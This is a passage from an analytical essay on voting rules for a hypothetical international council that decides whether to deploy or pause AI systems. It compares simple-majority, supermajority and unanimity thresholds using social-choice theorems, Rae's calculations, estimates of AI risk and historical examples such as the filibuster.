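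Courts could settle some of the remaining cases by drawing conclusions from what the council had already agreed. Suppose eight of the eleven members have voted that any system that fails a certain test must be off, and eight have voted that a particular system failed it. At least five members must have voted for both, and if they are consistent they want the system off. At most six can want it on, two short of the required eight, so a court that ordered it off would not contradict any decision the council could have made. With bare majorities of six on each question, as few as one member might have voted for both, and the court could be overruling the other ten. According to Goodin and List, an inference that involves three propositions, like this one, is safe if each premise has more than two thirds of the votes, which eight of eleven just exceeds. With four propositions the requirement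 rises to more than three quarters, or nine members, so the method suits only short arguments. It also works only if the council has agreed on a general test.

The symmetrical rule works best when there is a third option between yes and no. Goodin and List imagine a drug with mild benefits and mild side effects. The state could license it if it is 90 per cent certain that the drug works, ban it if it is 90 per cent certain that it does more harm than good, and otherwise let shops sell it as a folk remedy without official approval. The nearest equivalent for an AI system might be release to a small group of supervised users. A treaty that named such an intermediate option would settle what happens in a deadlock, but its drafters would still have to decide how restrictive that option should be, and their choice would again favour one side.

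### The size of the bias and its direction

May's theorem singles out simple majority but gives no way to distinguish one supermajority rule from another. To distinguish them, Hermida-Rivera (2025) weakens neutrality by degrees in *A Note on Qualified Majority Voting Rules*. Hermida-Rivera takes a lopsided vote as a sign that legislators are sure of their judgement and a close vote as a sign that they are not, and argues that unsure legislators should probably keep the status quo rather than adopt a risky and potentially costly reform.

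Under the weaker condition, q-neutrality, reversing everyone's preferences must reverse the result if at least q voters firmly support one of the options, and must otherwise leave it unchanged. With eleven members and q set at eight, reversing everyone's preferences must reverse the result of an eight-to-three vote but not of a seven-to-four vote.

Suppose a voting rule always picks one of two options, and let q be any number greater than half the number of voters. Hermida-Rivera proves that if the rule satisfies anonymity, q-neutrality and a simple form of responsiveness, then one option needs q votes to win and the other wins otherwise. Responsiveness here means that a winning option cannot lose by gaining a supporter.

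For each q, exactly two rules fit this description. If q is eight, one rule keeps a system off unless there are eight votes to deploy it, and the other lets a system run unless there are eight votes to pause it. Both satisfy the axioms. Once somebody has chosen q, the axioms therefore fix the size of the bias but not which option benefits.

Hermida-Rivera uses "the reform" as a label for whichever option has the higher threshold, q votes. The label makes the theorem sound like a defence of caution, but nothing in the axioms represents a status quo, risk or the harm done by errors. A government that wanted to protect AI companies could require q votes for a pause instead, describe the pause as the risky and costly reform, and cite the same theorem. Its opponents would need to argue about the consequences of deploying and pausing, because they could not fault the mathematics.

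The theorem is also a weak argument against simple majority. By definition, q-neutrality requires the result of a close vote to stay the same when preferences are reversed. Simple majority fails this condition at q = 8 because reversing the preferences in a seven-to-four vote reverses the result. Someone who thinks seven votes should beat four has no reason to accept the condition. Counting votes also cannot confirm the premise about people's certainty, since seven confident members may face four who can barely decide.

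No rule satisfies the three axioms if q is half the voters or fewer. If four members of the council firmly supported each option and three were indifferent, reversing all preferences would leave the numbers unchanged, so anonymity would require the same result and 4-neutrality the opposite one. Real institutions sometimes let a minority decide. Hermida-Rivera's example is the US Supreme Court, which hears a case if four of its nine justices vote to do so. When no justice is indifferent, however, this is the same as requiring six votes to refuse a case. Likewise, letting four council members pause a system would mean requiring eight votes to keep it running, and someone proposing the rule could describe it in whichever way sounded more moderate.

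### What the axioms leave open

May proved that only simple majority rule meets his four conditions, not that every vote ought to meet them. Rappaport, who defends supermajority rules in Law & Liberty, relies on this distinction when he argues that violating neutrality only means the rule must be justified. He tries to justify a higher threshold for public spending by arguing that special interests disproportionately favour spending laws, so the threshold offsets their influence.

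Rappaport compares such rules to the habits of a person who tends to overeat. If that person treated eating and not eating neutrally, deciding afresh each time, they would eat too much, so it is reasonable for them to make eating harder. The comparison shows convincingly that rational choice does not always require neutrality, but it fits the council less well. The person who overeats chooses the obstacle and is the one it restricts, whereas under the council's rule four members can block seven who may never have agreed to it. The comparison also depends on knowing which mistake the person tends to make. Someone who habitually skips meals needs an obstacle to skipping them, just as a council that tended to pause too readily would need a higher threshold for pausing.

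Rappaport also holds that democracy must be justified by its results, and that an abstract and contestable idea of equality is no reason to use an inferior procedure. Strict defenders of May's conditions disagree. Better decisions may not compensate for the loss of equal treatment if treating people's preferences equally matters in itself, whereas neutrality matters only as far as it improves results if voting is mainly a tool for deciding well. Both sides accept May's theorem, so it cannot settle the dispute.

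In their paper on plurality rule, Goodin and List defend May's conditions for ordinary elections but allow that some jury decisions, and referendums that favour the status quo, may call for weaker conditions. Whether a vote on an AI system resembles an election or a jury trial depends on how harmful it would be to pause the system wrongly or to deploy it wrongly, and therefore on the arguments for giving one option the benefit of the doubt.

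The theorem also assumes there are just two options. A council might have to choose between full release, limited release and a pause. Suppose three members want full release, three want limited release and five want a pause. If each votes for one option and the largest group wins, the council pauses the system. If the chair first asks whether to release the system in any form, six of the eleven say yes. Goodin and List prove that when each voter names a single option, choosing the one with the most votes is the only procedure that meets a generalised version of May's conditions. Both votes therefore satisfy May's conditions yet reach opposite results, so whoever draws up the list of options can favour one side without changing the thresholds.

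When voters rank three options, majority voting can also produce a cycle, in which full release beats limited release, limited release beats a pause and a pause beats full release. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin show in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* that simple majority nevertheless meets a standard set of conditions, including neutrality, for a wider range of voters' preferences than essentially any other rule. If they drop neutrality and require ties to be broken consistently, the most robust rule is instead unanimity with an order of precedence, under which the options stand in a fixed order and an earlier one prevails over a later one unless everybody prefers the later. The result holds equally whether a pause comes first, so that every member has to agree before a system can run, or full release comes first, so that every member has to agree before anything can restrict it.

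An earlier version of *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* says that rules that violate neutrality have built-in "preconceived rankings." Dasgupta and Maskin do not think such rankings are always wrong, but their example is constitutional amendment, where the rules protect whatever text is in force. The example therefore supports a rule requiring eight votes for any change better than it supports the council's rule.

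## What Rae's calculation shows about simple majority

If voting is mainly a tool for getting good results, a drafter needs to know how often each threshold gives people what they want. *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (Rae, 1969) works this out for a committee member who must choose a threshold before she knows what the committee will vote on or which side she will take. Rae found that simple majority minimizes the combined chance that the committee will reject a proposal she supports or adopt one she opposes.

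Rae made strong assumptions. He assumed that no member is indifferent and that each is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, whatever the others do. He also assumed that all proposals matter equally and that a member minds unwanted action exactly as much as unwanted inaction. He assumed equal intensity because he found comparing intensities intractable.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had already suggested that simple majority would tend to harm members least in roughly these conditions, but had not proved it. *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) showed that no other threshold does as well, whatever the size of the committee.

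### Eleven members who might take either side

Suppose the council votes on a new system, deployment needs q votes, and each member favours it with probability one half. A member who supports deployment gets her way if at least q − 1 of the other ten do too. A member who opposes it gets her way if at most q − 1 of the others support it. Between them, these conditions cover every possible number of supporters among the ten, and they overlap only at exactly q − 1. Since she is equally likely to be on either side,

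chance of getting her way = 1/2 + C(10, q − 1) / 2^11,

where C(10, q − 1) is the number of ways to pick q − 1 members out of ten. She would get her way half the time even if the council ignored her. The rest comes from votes in which hers is decisive, which happens when exactly q − 1 of the others support deployment. An even split among the other ten is the likeliest division, so a threshold of six makes her vote decisive most often.

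| Votes needed to deploy | Supporters get their way | Opponents get their way | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 7 | 38% | 83% | 60% |
| 8 | 17% | 95% | 56% |
| 9 | 5% | 99% | 52% |
| 10 | 1% | 99.9% | 50.5% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 100% | 50% |

These figures include votes in which all eleven members oppose deployment. Rae left such votes out, which lowers the chances slightly but does not change the best threshold.

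With a threshold of eight votes, supporters of deployment get their way about 17 per cent of the time and opponents about 95 per cent. That is 45 percentage points lower for supporters and 32 higher for opponents than under simple majority. A member who expects to be on each side equally often would therefore lose about six more votes in every hundred on new systems. Votes on pausing a running system are unaffected, because the council already decides those by simple majority.

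Raising the threshold one vote at a time shows why simple majority wins. Going from six to seven changes the result only when exactly six members support deployment, and it then disappoints six people and pleases five. Going from seven to eight disappoints seven and pleases four, and each further step is worse. Lowering the threshold from six to five lets five members override six. Rae observed that any other rule can disappoint more than half the members in a single vote, which simple majority in a committee of eleven never does.

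This argument needs fewer assumptions than Rae made. It still holds if most members lean towards deployment or if they influence one another, because simple majority gives the larger group what it wants, however that group formed. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) notes that the standard proof extends to any pattern of correlated preferences, provided everyone has the same amount at stake.

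### Members who can guess their side

Simple majority is best for the average member, but a member who can predict her own votes may prefer another rule. Suppose one member expects to favour 30 per cent of deployments, while each of the other ten remains equally likely to vote for or against. Her best threshold is eight votes, which gives her what she wants 71 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent under simple majority. A member who expects to favour 70 per cent of deployments would choose a threshold of four, and would get her way only 40 per cent of the time under the eight-vote rule.

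With eleven members, the best threshold for such a person is eleven times the share of votes in which she expects to oppose deployment, rounded up. A threshold of eight is therefore best for someone who expects to favour between about 27 and 36 per cent of deployments. A government that already knows whether it will usually want AI systems running can do this calculation before signing a treaty, so negotiations over the threshold would probably repeat the disagreement over deployment.

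Alliances also change the result. Rae calculated that in a committee of five under simple majority, members who vote independently get their way eleven times in sixteen. If three members first settle their position among themselves and then vote together, those three get their way twelve times in sixteen. In the council, members of a bloc of six would get their way about 66 per cent of the time and the other five members only half the time, even though the rule is neutral and gives everyone one vote.

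### When one mistake costs more than the other

Rae recognised that a person who dislikes change would weigh an unwanted change more heavily than unwanted inaction. Suppose each supporter gains G from a deployment and each opponent loses L. If k of the n members support it, the total benefit is kG − (n − k)L. This is positive when

k/n > L / (G + L).

The best rule deploys the system whenever the share of votes in favor exceeds L/(G + L). *Optimal majority threshold in a stochastic environment* (Malyshev, 2019) gives a short proof, which shows that this threshold accepts every division of votes in which the expected gains exceed the losses and rejects all others. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) states the same result for members whose gains and losses vary unpredictably. G and L are then averages, and the members must be alike in advance, so that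 nobody can tell who will care most.

If L equals G, the formula gives one half, which is Rae's answer. If L is twice G, it gives two thirds, which means eight of eleven votes. Eight is also the right threshold for any L from 1.75 to just under about 2.67 times G. With seven votes, supporters gain 7G and opponents lose 4L, so the proposal should fail if L is at least 1.75 times G. With eight votes, supporters gain 8G and opponents lose 3L, so it should pass if L is less than about 2.67 times G.

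| Best threshold for eleven members | Opponent's loss as a multiple of a supporter's gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.1 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.1 to 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.83 to 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.2 to 1.75 |
| 8 | 1.75 to 2.67 |
| 9 | 2.67 to 4.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 to 10 |
| 11 | More than 10 |

Someone who defends the council's threshold on these grounds has to believe that L/G lies between 1.75 and 2.67. Believing that a wrong deployment is worse than a wrong pause is not enough, because that is also true when L/G is 1.1, where simple majority is best, and when it is 20, where unanimity is best. Someone who defends simple majority has to either believe that L and G are within about a fifth of each other or have no idea which is larger.

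The dispute over neutrality therefore becomes a dispute over L/G. An opponent of deployment can say that simple majority is the biased rule if L is twice G, because it gives a large loss the same weight as a small gain. A supporter can answer that the estimate of L came from people who already wanted a pause. Both can accept the formula and still disagree about the threshold, for much the same reasons they disagree about the system.

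The formula, which takes no account of whether a system is already running, also poses a problem for the council's lower threshold for pausing. If L is twice G, a system should run with eight supporters but not with seven, so four votes should be enough to pause it. The council requires six, which is right for running systems only if L/G has fallen to 1.2 or less, at least 31 per cent below the lowest ratio that justifies requiring eight votes to deploy a new one.

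Such a drop is possible. Months of safe operation might lower the expected loss, and people who have come to rely on a system would lose more if it were switched off. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, puts the yearly benefit of AI chatbots to American users at $172 billion in March 2026, up from $116 billion in July 2025. But a system's dangers might become apparent only after its release, which would raise L/G and strengthen the case for an easy pause.

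Rae quotes Rousseau's maxim that the more urgent a matter is, the smaller the majority it should need. The maxim could justify a lower threshold for pausing AI in an emergency, but it would also make it easier to approve an urgent deployment, such as the release of a system that could stop a cyberattack.

### Estimates of what delay and haste would cost

Recent estimates of the harms of AI policy point to thresholds at both ends of the table. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, emphasises the harm of delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that superintelligence, if it went well, would produce treatments that prevent most of these deaths. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if it goes well, which is the life expectancy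 of someone who keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

This converts into a threshold of L/(G + L), where G is the 1,360 years that a successful launch would add and L is the 40 years that a failed one would destroy. The result is 40/1,400, or about 3 per cent, so one vote out of eleven would be enough to deploy. The conversion crudely treats the share of members who vote to deploy as the probability that the system is safe, but it puts different estimates on one scale.

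Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, emphasise the danger of deploying too soon. They imagine a planner who acts for humanity and chooses between growth of 1.75 per cent a year without transformative AI and much faster growth with it, perhaps 30 per cent, at the risk of immediate extinction. The planner discounts future welfare by 3 per cent a year.

The highest risk this planner would accept depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists call risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and the planner would accept a 45 per cent chance of extinction. Above 1, welfare has a ceiling, so even enormous wealth adds little to what people would lose by dying. At 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the highest acceptable risk is 0.28 per cent. (One sentence in their paper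 misprints this as 0.0028 per cent, but their table has the right figure.)

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk | Votes needed out of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: launch now or never | 97% | 1 |
| Growiec and Prettner: risk aversion 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 1 |
| Growiec and Prettner: risk aversion 1 | 45% | 7 |
| The same, with growth of 20% instead of 30% | 35% | 8 |
| Growiec and Prettner: risk aversion 1.5 | 0.28% | 11 |

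The council's eight votes appear in the table for only one combination of assumptions, and changing the growth rate from 20 to 30 per cent removes them. A drafter could find a defensible model to support almost any threshold. Growiec and Prettner urge caution, because economists have rarely applied this measure of risk aversion to extinction. They also suspect that the political leaders and chief executives who will make the decision are unusually willing to gamble. If so, those people would probably set a lower threshold than most of the public would.

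Bostrom's figure of 97 per cent counts only people alive today. In a note to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises them not to fixate on the numbers, since the paper leaves out other important factors. The comparison with never launching also fits few real votes, because a council would usually be choosing between deploying a system now and later. Bostrom also studies that choice, and in many of his models the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

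His own life expectancies give the opposite threshold when the alternative is a one-year pause. If people have 40 years left on average, about one in forty dies each year, so launching a safe system now instead of next year gains the average person about 34 years. If the system instead has a fatal flaw that another year of work would certainly fix, launching now costs the average person about 1,366 years. The loss L is then about 40 times the gain G, so deployment needs all eleven votes.

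If the extra year had only one chance in twenty of fixing such a flaw, L would be about twice G and the right threshold would be eight votes. So the threshold depends heavily on what researchers would achieve during the pause, which neither side can measure in advance. A pause that brought no progress on safety would only delay the benefits and not justify requiring any extra votes.

For less powerful systems, the stakes are easier to express in money. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. The Stanford paper's average value for access to chatbots, $124.50 a month, comes to about $1,500 a year. On these figures, a year's use would justify a risk of death of at most about 0.015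 per cent. Today's chatbots probably pose far less risk than that, so L/G might well favour deploying them. A treaty that set one threshold for all systems would therefore set the wrong threshold for some of them.

### When members' preferences move together

Members of an AI council would read the same incident reports, so their votes would not be independent. Schmitz and Tröger studied which rules serve members best when preferences are correlated and vary in strength. They assumed that the two options are equally likely to attract any given strength of support.

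Their main result is that simple majority remains the best rule if preferences are positively related, in the sense that the more strongly one member favours an option, the more likely she thinks it is that the others strongly favour it too. Their example is a possible military threat that would make everyone keener on defence spending. A frightening AI incident would presumably have a similar effect on support for a pause, so members' shared reaction to the news does not justify requiring a supermajority.

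Simple majority can fail when the minority tends to care more than the majority. Suppose three members vote on an issue where one side is popular, but nobody knows in advance which. Each member has a 90 per cent chance of mildly preferring the popular side, with 1 unit at stake, and a 10 per cent chance of strongly preferring the other, with 3 units at stake. When the vote splits two to one, nine times in ten the lone member has 3 units at stake and the other two have 2 combined. One time in ten, the lone member has 1 unit at stake and the other two have 6 combined. On average, the lone member has 0.4 units more at stake than the other two combined, so following the majority in a split vote is worse than tossing a coin.

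The best rule for cases like this chooses an option only if all three voters support it, and otherwise decides by coin toss. AI could produce such cases, for instance if a system brought small benefits to most countries but destroyed the main industries of a few.

This supports a high threshold but gives no reason to apply it only to deployment. Schmitz and Tröger prove that replacing the coin toss with a fixed default leaves members' expected benefit unchanged, and by symmetry it doesn't matter which option is the default. A drafter who wants to require a supermajority only for deployment needs evidence that the countries with the most at stake will usually be on a particular side.

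### When some members have more at stake

That evidence changes the best threshold even if every member minds the two mistakes equally. *The price of 'one person, one vote'* (Azrieli, 2018) cites a theorem from Azrieli's earlier work with Semin Kim on members who differ in how likely they are to support a proposal. Under the theorem, the best rule that gives everyone an equal vote is still a fixed threshold, but it need not be simple majority, even when each member would gain as much from one result as she would lose from the other.

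Suppose three of the council's members each have 5 units at stake and oppose 90 per cent of deployments, while the other eight each have 1 unit at stake and favour 90 per cent of them. A vote of eight to three for deployment usually means that eight members gain 8 units in total and three lose 15, so the system should stay off. With nine votes in favour, at least one of the three must support deployment, and it does more good than harm on average, so the best threshold is nine.

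If the three members with the most at stake usually favoured deployment instead, perhaps because they badly needed new medicines, and the other eight usually opposed it, the best threshold would be three. With equal votes, the direction of the bias depends on which countries have the most at stake. A treaty could address this directly by giving countries different numbers of votes, since the best rule is always a weighted majority when votes need not be equal. Governments would then have to agree on how much each had at stake.

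Letting members report how strongly they feel seems a more natural solution, but each would have a reason to exaggerate. Azrieli and colleagues studied rules that use such reports, treat members alike and make honesty each member's best policy. They prove that with two members, no such rule improves on the better of two simple ones: requiring both votes, or letting either member approve the proposal alone. A council of just the United States and China, such as the one in MIRI's draft, would therefore gain nothing overall from counting intensity if it had to treat the two governments alike.

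With three or more members, a rule that uses the reported sizes of gains and losses sometimes does better than one that only counts votes. In one example, two members usually either gain 10 or lose 100 from a reform, while a third usually gains or loses 1. The best vote-counting rule is unanimity, because a member who objects may be about to lose 100. Unanimity produces an average total benefit of about 2.6. A rule that also adopts the reform when two members report gains of 10 and one reports a loss of 1 raises that average to 5, because a mild objection no longer blocks a large gain.

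This rule needs strange provisions to keep members honest. Without them, the third member could block the reform by reporting a loss of 100 when her real loss was 1. To remove that temptation, the rule adopts the reform when all three members report a loss of 100. That combination almost never occurs in the example, but no government would sign an AI treaty that required deploying a system because every member had reported that it would be disastrous. The rule also works only if the designer and the members know exactly how likely each gain and loss is. Azrieli and colleagues note that if honesty must be each member's best strategy whatever she believes about the others, the only rules left are those that ignore intensity.

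In large elections, turnout can indicate how strongly people feel without anyone having to report it. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, show that when voting is voluntary and takes some effort, people who care more are more likely to vote, and simple majority then picks the option with the greater total benefit. Under a two-thirds rule, each vote against offsets two votes in favour, so opponents' interests get double weight when everyone votes. When voting is voluntary, that extra power also brings more opponents to the polls, and their interests get four times the weight of supporters' interests. A supermajority rule in a national referendum on AI would therefore tilt the result further towards opponents than the formula for a council suggests. Governments on a small council would nearly always vote, so their turnout would reveal little about how strongly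 they feel.

### A threshold that rises when things are going well

All these rules fix the threshold in advance. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, argues that the threshold should depend on how well people are doing under the status quo. Each person's welfare is measured from 0 to 1. If the current average is known but nobody knows what a proposed policy would bring, Manski recommends adopting the policy when the share of voters who support it exceeds that average. With eleven voters, the policy would need eight votes if average welfare is 0.7 and four if it is 0.3.

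The reasoning is close to that behind the L/(G + L) formula. If everyone's welfare is now 0.7, a supporter can gain at most 0.3 and an opponent can lose at most 0.7. Substituting these limits for G and L gives 0.7/(0.3 + 0.7), which is 0.7 again. Manski derives the rule by minimising the largest possible regret, the most that the chosen policy could fall short of the rejected one. A planner who cared only about the worst case would keep the status quo however the vote went.

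Manski knows of no existing voting procedure that works like this, and it would be hard to use for AI. Members would have to agree on a number for the world's present welfare, and comfortable countries would have reason to report a high one. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are satisfied with their lives. Their low welfare would reduce the threshold under Manski's rule, but a fixed supermajority threshold would stay the same. Rae made a related complaint about unanimity in 1975.

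Manski's rule protects the status quo, so it offers little support for a rule that favours pausing. If average welfare were still 0.7 after a system was deployed, a pause would also need eight votes. The council's six votes would be right only if average welfare had fallen to between about 0.45 and 0.55 while the system was running. A council that expected such a fall would have had good reason not to deploy the system.

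### A danger that members share

The formula fits decisions in which members know their own interests and those interests differ. Azrieli and colleagues use the example of a homeowners' association deciding whether to renovate its pool. A member who says the work isn't worth it to her is probably right, and her neighbour can be equally right to want it.

Many votes on AI would be different. A government that opposes a system because developers may lose control of it is warning of harm to everyone, including the governments that voted to deploy. If the warning is wrong, the opponents will share in the benefits.

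Suppose L is twice G and the council votes seven to four for deployment. Under the formula, losses of 8G outweigh gains of 7G, so the system stays off. But if all the members face the same danger, the real result is either a gain of 11G or a loss of 22G, not a net loss of G. Deployment is then worthwhile if the chance that the system is safe exceeds two thirds. That chance could be much higher than the seven-elevenths share of votes if the members are good judges who examined the system separately, or much lower if all seven relied on the same flawed safety test.

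## The charge that unanimity protects those who already benefit

Letting each member of a group veto a decision may seem the fairest rule when a bad decision could harm them all. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for this rule in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that any other rule lets a majority harm a minority without compensating it, much as a factory's smoke harms its neighbours. If a proposal needs every vote, the group cannot harm a member without that member's consent. Useful changes remain possible because the people who gain can pay the people who lose. For instance, the factory's neighbours could help pay for a filter. If bargaining took no time or money and the neighbours still could not offer enough to satisfy the owners, Buchanan and Tullock would conclude that the smoke was not doing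 enough harm to justify the filter.

Bargaining takes time and effort, so Buchanan and Tullock did not recommend unanimity for everyday decisions. They expected people to agree unanimously on a constitution that let smaller majorities decide ordinary questions. Vanberg (2021), in *A Square Peg in a Round Hole*, considers such an agreement realistic if the rules will last so long that nobody can tell whom they will favour. An AI treaty has the same two levels, because governments join only by consent and the council can then decide by six votes or by eight. But governments that can already predict their own votes would know which rules serve their interests.

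### A default that could not win the vote

Unanimity protects people from changes they dislike, but it doesn't help people who already dislike how things are. The philosopher Brian Barry made this point in *Political Argument* (1965). His reply to someone who says that a reform lacks the required majority was that it would be impossible to get that majority "for the status quo, either" (quoted in Goodin and List).

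Barry's example is a railway compartment with no sign about smoking. Three of its five passengers want to forbid smoking and two want to smoke. If a ban needs all five votes, a single smoker can block it, and if smoking needs all five votes, a single objector can prevent it. A unanimity rule therefore can't settle the matter unless it also specifies what happens when the vote fails. Barry concludes that without a reason to presume in favour of one option, people should accept a simple majority, which here means a ban.

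The same problem arose in a camp of the Occupy movement, where some activists regarded every method except consensus as oppressive. Bruenig (2013), in *Adventures in consensus*, describes a proposal there to ban smoking. Supporters of consensus usually say that a proposal without full agreement doesn't go forward. Bruenig answers that people may disagree about what "not going forward" means, and would then need unanimous agreement on that too.

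### Why a veto cannot protect everyone

Barry's point leaves open whether a better-designed rule could require everyone's consent to any outcome. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argues that no such rule can exist. Suppose two people disagree about whether an AI system should run. The system must be either on or off, so one of them will get an outcome they did not consent to. A universal right of consent would let each person reject the outcome they dislike, which would rule out both outcomes. Goodin and List quote a passage in which Rae says that people could refuse both to change a policy and to keep it.

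Either the default or the proposed change will happen, so a veto over changes can't protect everyone from an outcome they don't want. It lets those who prefer the default, however few, impose it on everyone else.

Rae rejects two ways to avoid this conclusion. The first is the claim that a government that does nothing has imposed nothing. Rae cites the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who held that inaction is as much a choice of policy as action. If the government leaves its policy alone while one citizen injures another, the victim has not consented to the result. The second is compromise, but a compromise also excludes every other outcome. If a council allows only supervised release of a system, it satisfies neither the members who wanted full release nor those who wanted a pause, and either group could withhold its consent.

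"Everyone must agree" can also describe quite different rules. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, whose 1896 work Buchanan drew on, wanted public spending to require near-unanimous approval. On Rae's reading, his scheme required unanimity to continue existing spending as well as to increase it, so the default was no spending, even for a programme that had run for years. The table applies three such rules to the eleven-member council when one member disagrees with the other ten.

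| What needs all eleven votes | New system: ten want it to run | Running system: ten want it off |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | It stays off | It keeps running |
| Running a system, including one already in use | It stays off | It goes off |
| Keeping a system off, including a new one | It runs | It keeps running |

Under the rule that requires unanimity for any change, the dissenter defeats the other ten in both cases. Under each of the other two rules, a dissenter can win only if it wants one particular outcome. A government that asks for "a veto" over AI could mean any of these three rules.

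A veto can prolong a harmful activity as easily as it can prevent one. Rae quotes a warning by Alexander Hamilton in *Federalist* 22, an essay defending the proposed US Constitution. Hamilton imagined the United States fighting a war alongside an ally and needing to make peace while the ally wanted to keep fighting. If a small group could block a peace treaty, the ally would need to bribe only that group. Similarly, if a pause needed every government's consent, a company could block a pause on its system by winning over one government. Under the eleven-member council's rule, it would need to win over six. Once a pause was in force, however, a group that profited from it could prolong it by winning over four.

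Rae's argument refutes only the claim that unanimity is the one rule that coerces nobody. Majority rule is still not a form of consent, since a majority also imposes outcomes on people who reject them, and Rae acknowledges that other voting rules share many of the faults he finds in unanimity. People therefore have to compare how many members each rule disappoints and how badly. Rae's earlier calculation does this, and favours simple majority if an unwanted change and unwanted inaction do equal harm.

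This argument weakens the case for supermajority rules more than the case for unanimity. A rule that requires eight of eleven votes can still overrule three members, and those three have consented no more than five members overruled by a simple majority. That is a problem for people who regard supermajority rules as the nearest practical approximation to everyone's consent. Rae remarks that, by a strict standard of consent, even a rule that requires every vote but one is no different in kind from majority rule or dictatorship.

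### Whether high thresholds help the weakest minority

Many people defend supermajorities as a protection for minorities. *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (Munger and Vanberg 2021) quotes critics including the political scientist Anthony McGann, who argues that supermajorities can do the reverse. McGann imagines eight voters split into two groups of three and one group of two. Each group has its own favourite policy and ranks other policies by how close they are to it. On an AI council, three members might want wide release, three might want a long pause, and two might want release for medical research only.

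| Votes needed out of eight | Smallest alliance that can change the policy | Position of the group of two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any two groups | It can win by joining either larger group |
| 6 | The two larger groups | The others do not need its votes |
| 7 | All three groups | It can block a change, but needs the others to get one |

With a threshold of five, all three groups have the same bargaining power, although one is smaller. Raising the threshold to six, supposedly to protect minorities, makes the smallest group irrelevant. The two larger groups can agree on any policy between the ones they each prefer, and the two remaining members cannot stop them or offer either group a better deal. At seven, the smallest group regains some influence, but only over changes to the current policy. If that policy is bad for its members, they are stuck with it until nearly everyone agrees to change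 it.

McGann generalises this by asking how bad a policy could be for a voter who could not find enough allies to replace it. Any alliance large enough to change a policy under a high threshold is also large enough under a lower one, but the reverse isn't true. Raising the threshold therefore never improves the worst policy a voter could be stuck with, and may make it worse. Someone who did not know which group she would belong to, and cared most about the worst position she might end up in, should choose simple majority.

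This argument assumes that people can repair a bad decision by finding new allies later. A council can lift a pause, so the assumption holds for pauses, and the argument counts against requiring eight votes to restart a system. The assumption is weaker for some deployments. If a developer publishes a model's weights and others copy them, a minority gains little by persuading the majority a year later. McGann's example also requires several possible policies to bargain over. In a single vote on whether to run one system, the group of two would have nothing to trade unless the members linked that vote to other decisions.

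A high threshold also protects the wording of a law rather than its effects. McGann observes that efficient computers have changed what privacy laws do even where legislators have not amended them. If a minority accepted a supermajority rule because it liked the existing law, technology could make that law harmful to it years later, when it no longer had enough votes to respond.

The historical evidence comes mostly from the United States. John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina politician who defended slavery, argued in the 1840s that each major interest in society should have to approve a law. He had opposed federal tariffs on his state's behalf in 1828, and Rae thinks Calhoun needed a doctrine that would protect the South from new federal policies and give it a way out of existing ones. A rule that protected the status quo would have achieved only the first. The equal number of slave and free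 states gave the South something close to a veto in the Senate until the 1850s.

Senators from the South later relied on the filibuster, which means prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Ending debate on most bills now takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. McGann, following Dahl, concludes that politicians have used the filibuster, the equal representation of states and judicial review to obstruct fundamental rights, above all the civil rights of Black people in the South, far more often than to protect them. Dahl also found no evidence that rights were safer in the United States than in European democracies with far fewer checks on the majority.

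These vetoes protected white southerners, a minority with seats in the Senate, but not Black Americans, the minority that most needed protection, because enslaved people had no vote and southern states later kept most Black citizens from voting. Similarly, if each government on an AI council had a veto, it would help the people an AI system might harm only when their own government used it for them. Countries outside the council would have no veto.

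The history of the filibuster is weaker evidence against vetoes in general. Segregation was the law in the South, and the filibuster protected it by making existing law harder to change. If equal rights had already been secure, the filibuster would have made them harder to repeal. For AI, too, the case for a veto depends on whether the arrangement it protects deserves protection.

### Buchanan's answer

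Buchanan's longest reply to this kind of criticism grew out of a dispute about cedar rust, a plant disease that lives harmlessly on red cedars and then attacks nearby apple trees. In 1914 Virginia passed a law that let a state official order cedars within two miles of an orchard to be destroyed, without compensating their owners. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), reasoning that doing nothing and letting the disease ruin the orchards would also have been a choice by the state.

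Petach's *Whose State and Whose Economy?* traces the argument that the economist Warren Samuels and Buchanan had about the case, starting in 1971. Samuels thought the case showed that a government can't avoid taking sides. The cedar owners objected to losing their trees, and the apple growers would have objected to losing their fruit. A rule that the state should act only with everyone's consent gave no guidance, because inaction didn't have everyone's consent either. Rae made the same argument four years later.

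Buchanan answered that the apple growers might have bought out the cedar owners without the state. If there were too many owners for that, he thought the state could act but should have compensated the people whose trees it destroyed. He added that both groups might have accepted majority voting in advance, knowing they would sometimes lose. In that case, the Court needed to ask only whether the legislature had followed the constitution. He also feared that nobody would have a reason to bargain if the state could redefine property rights at any time.

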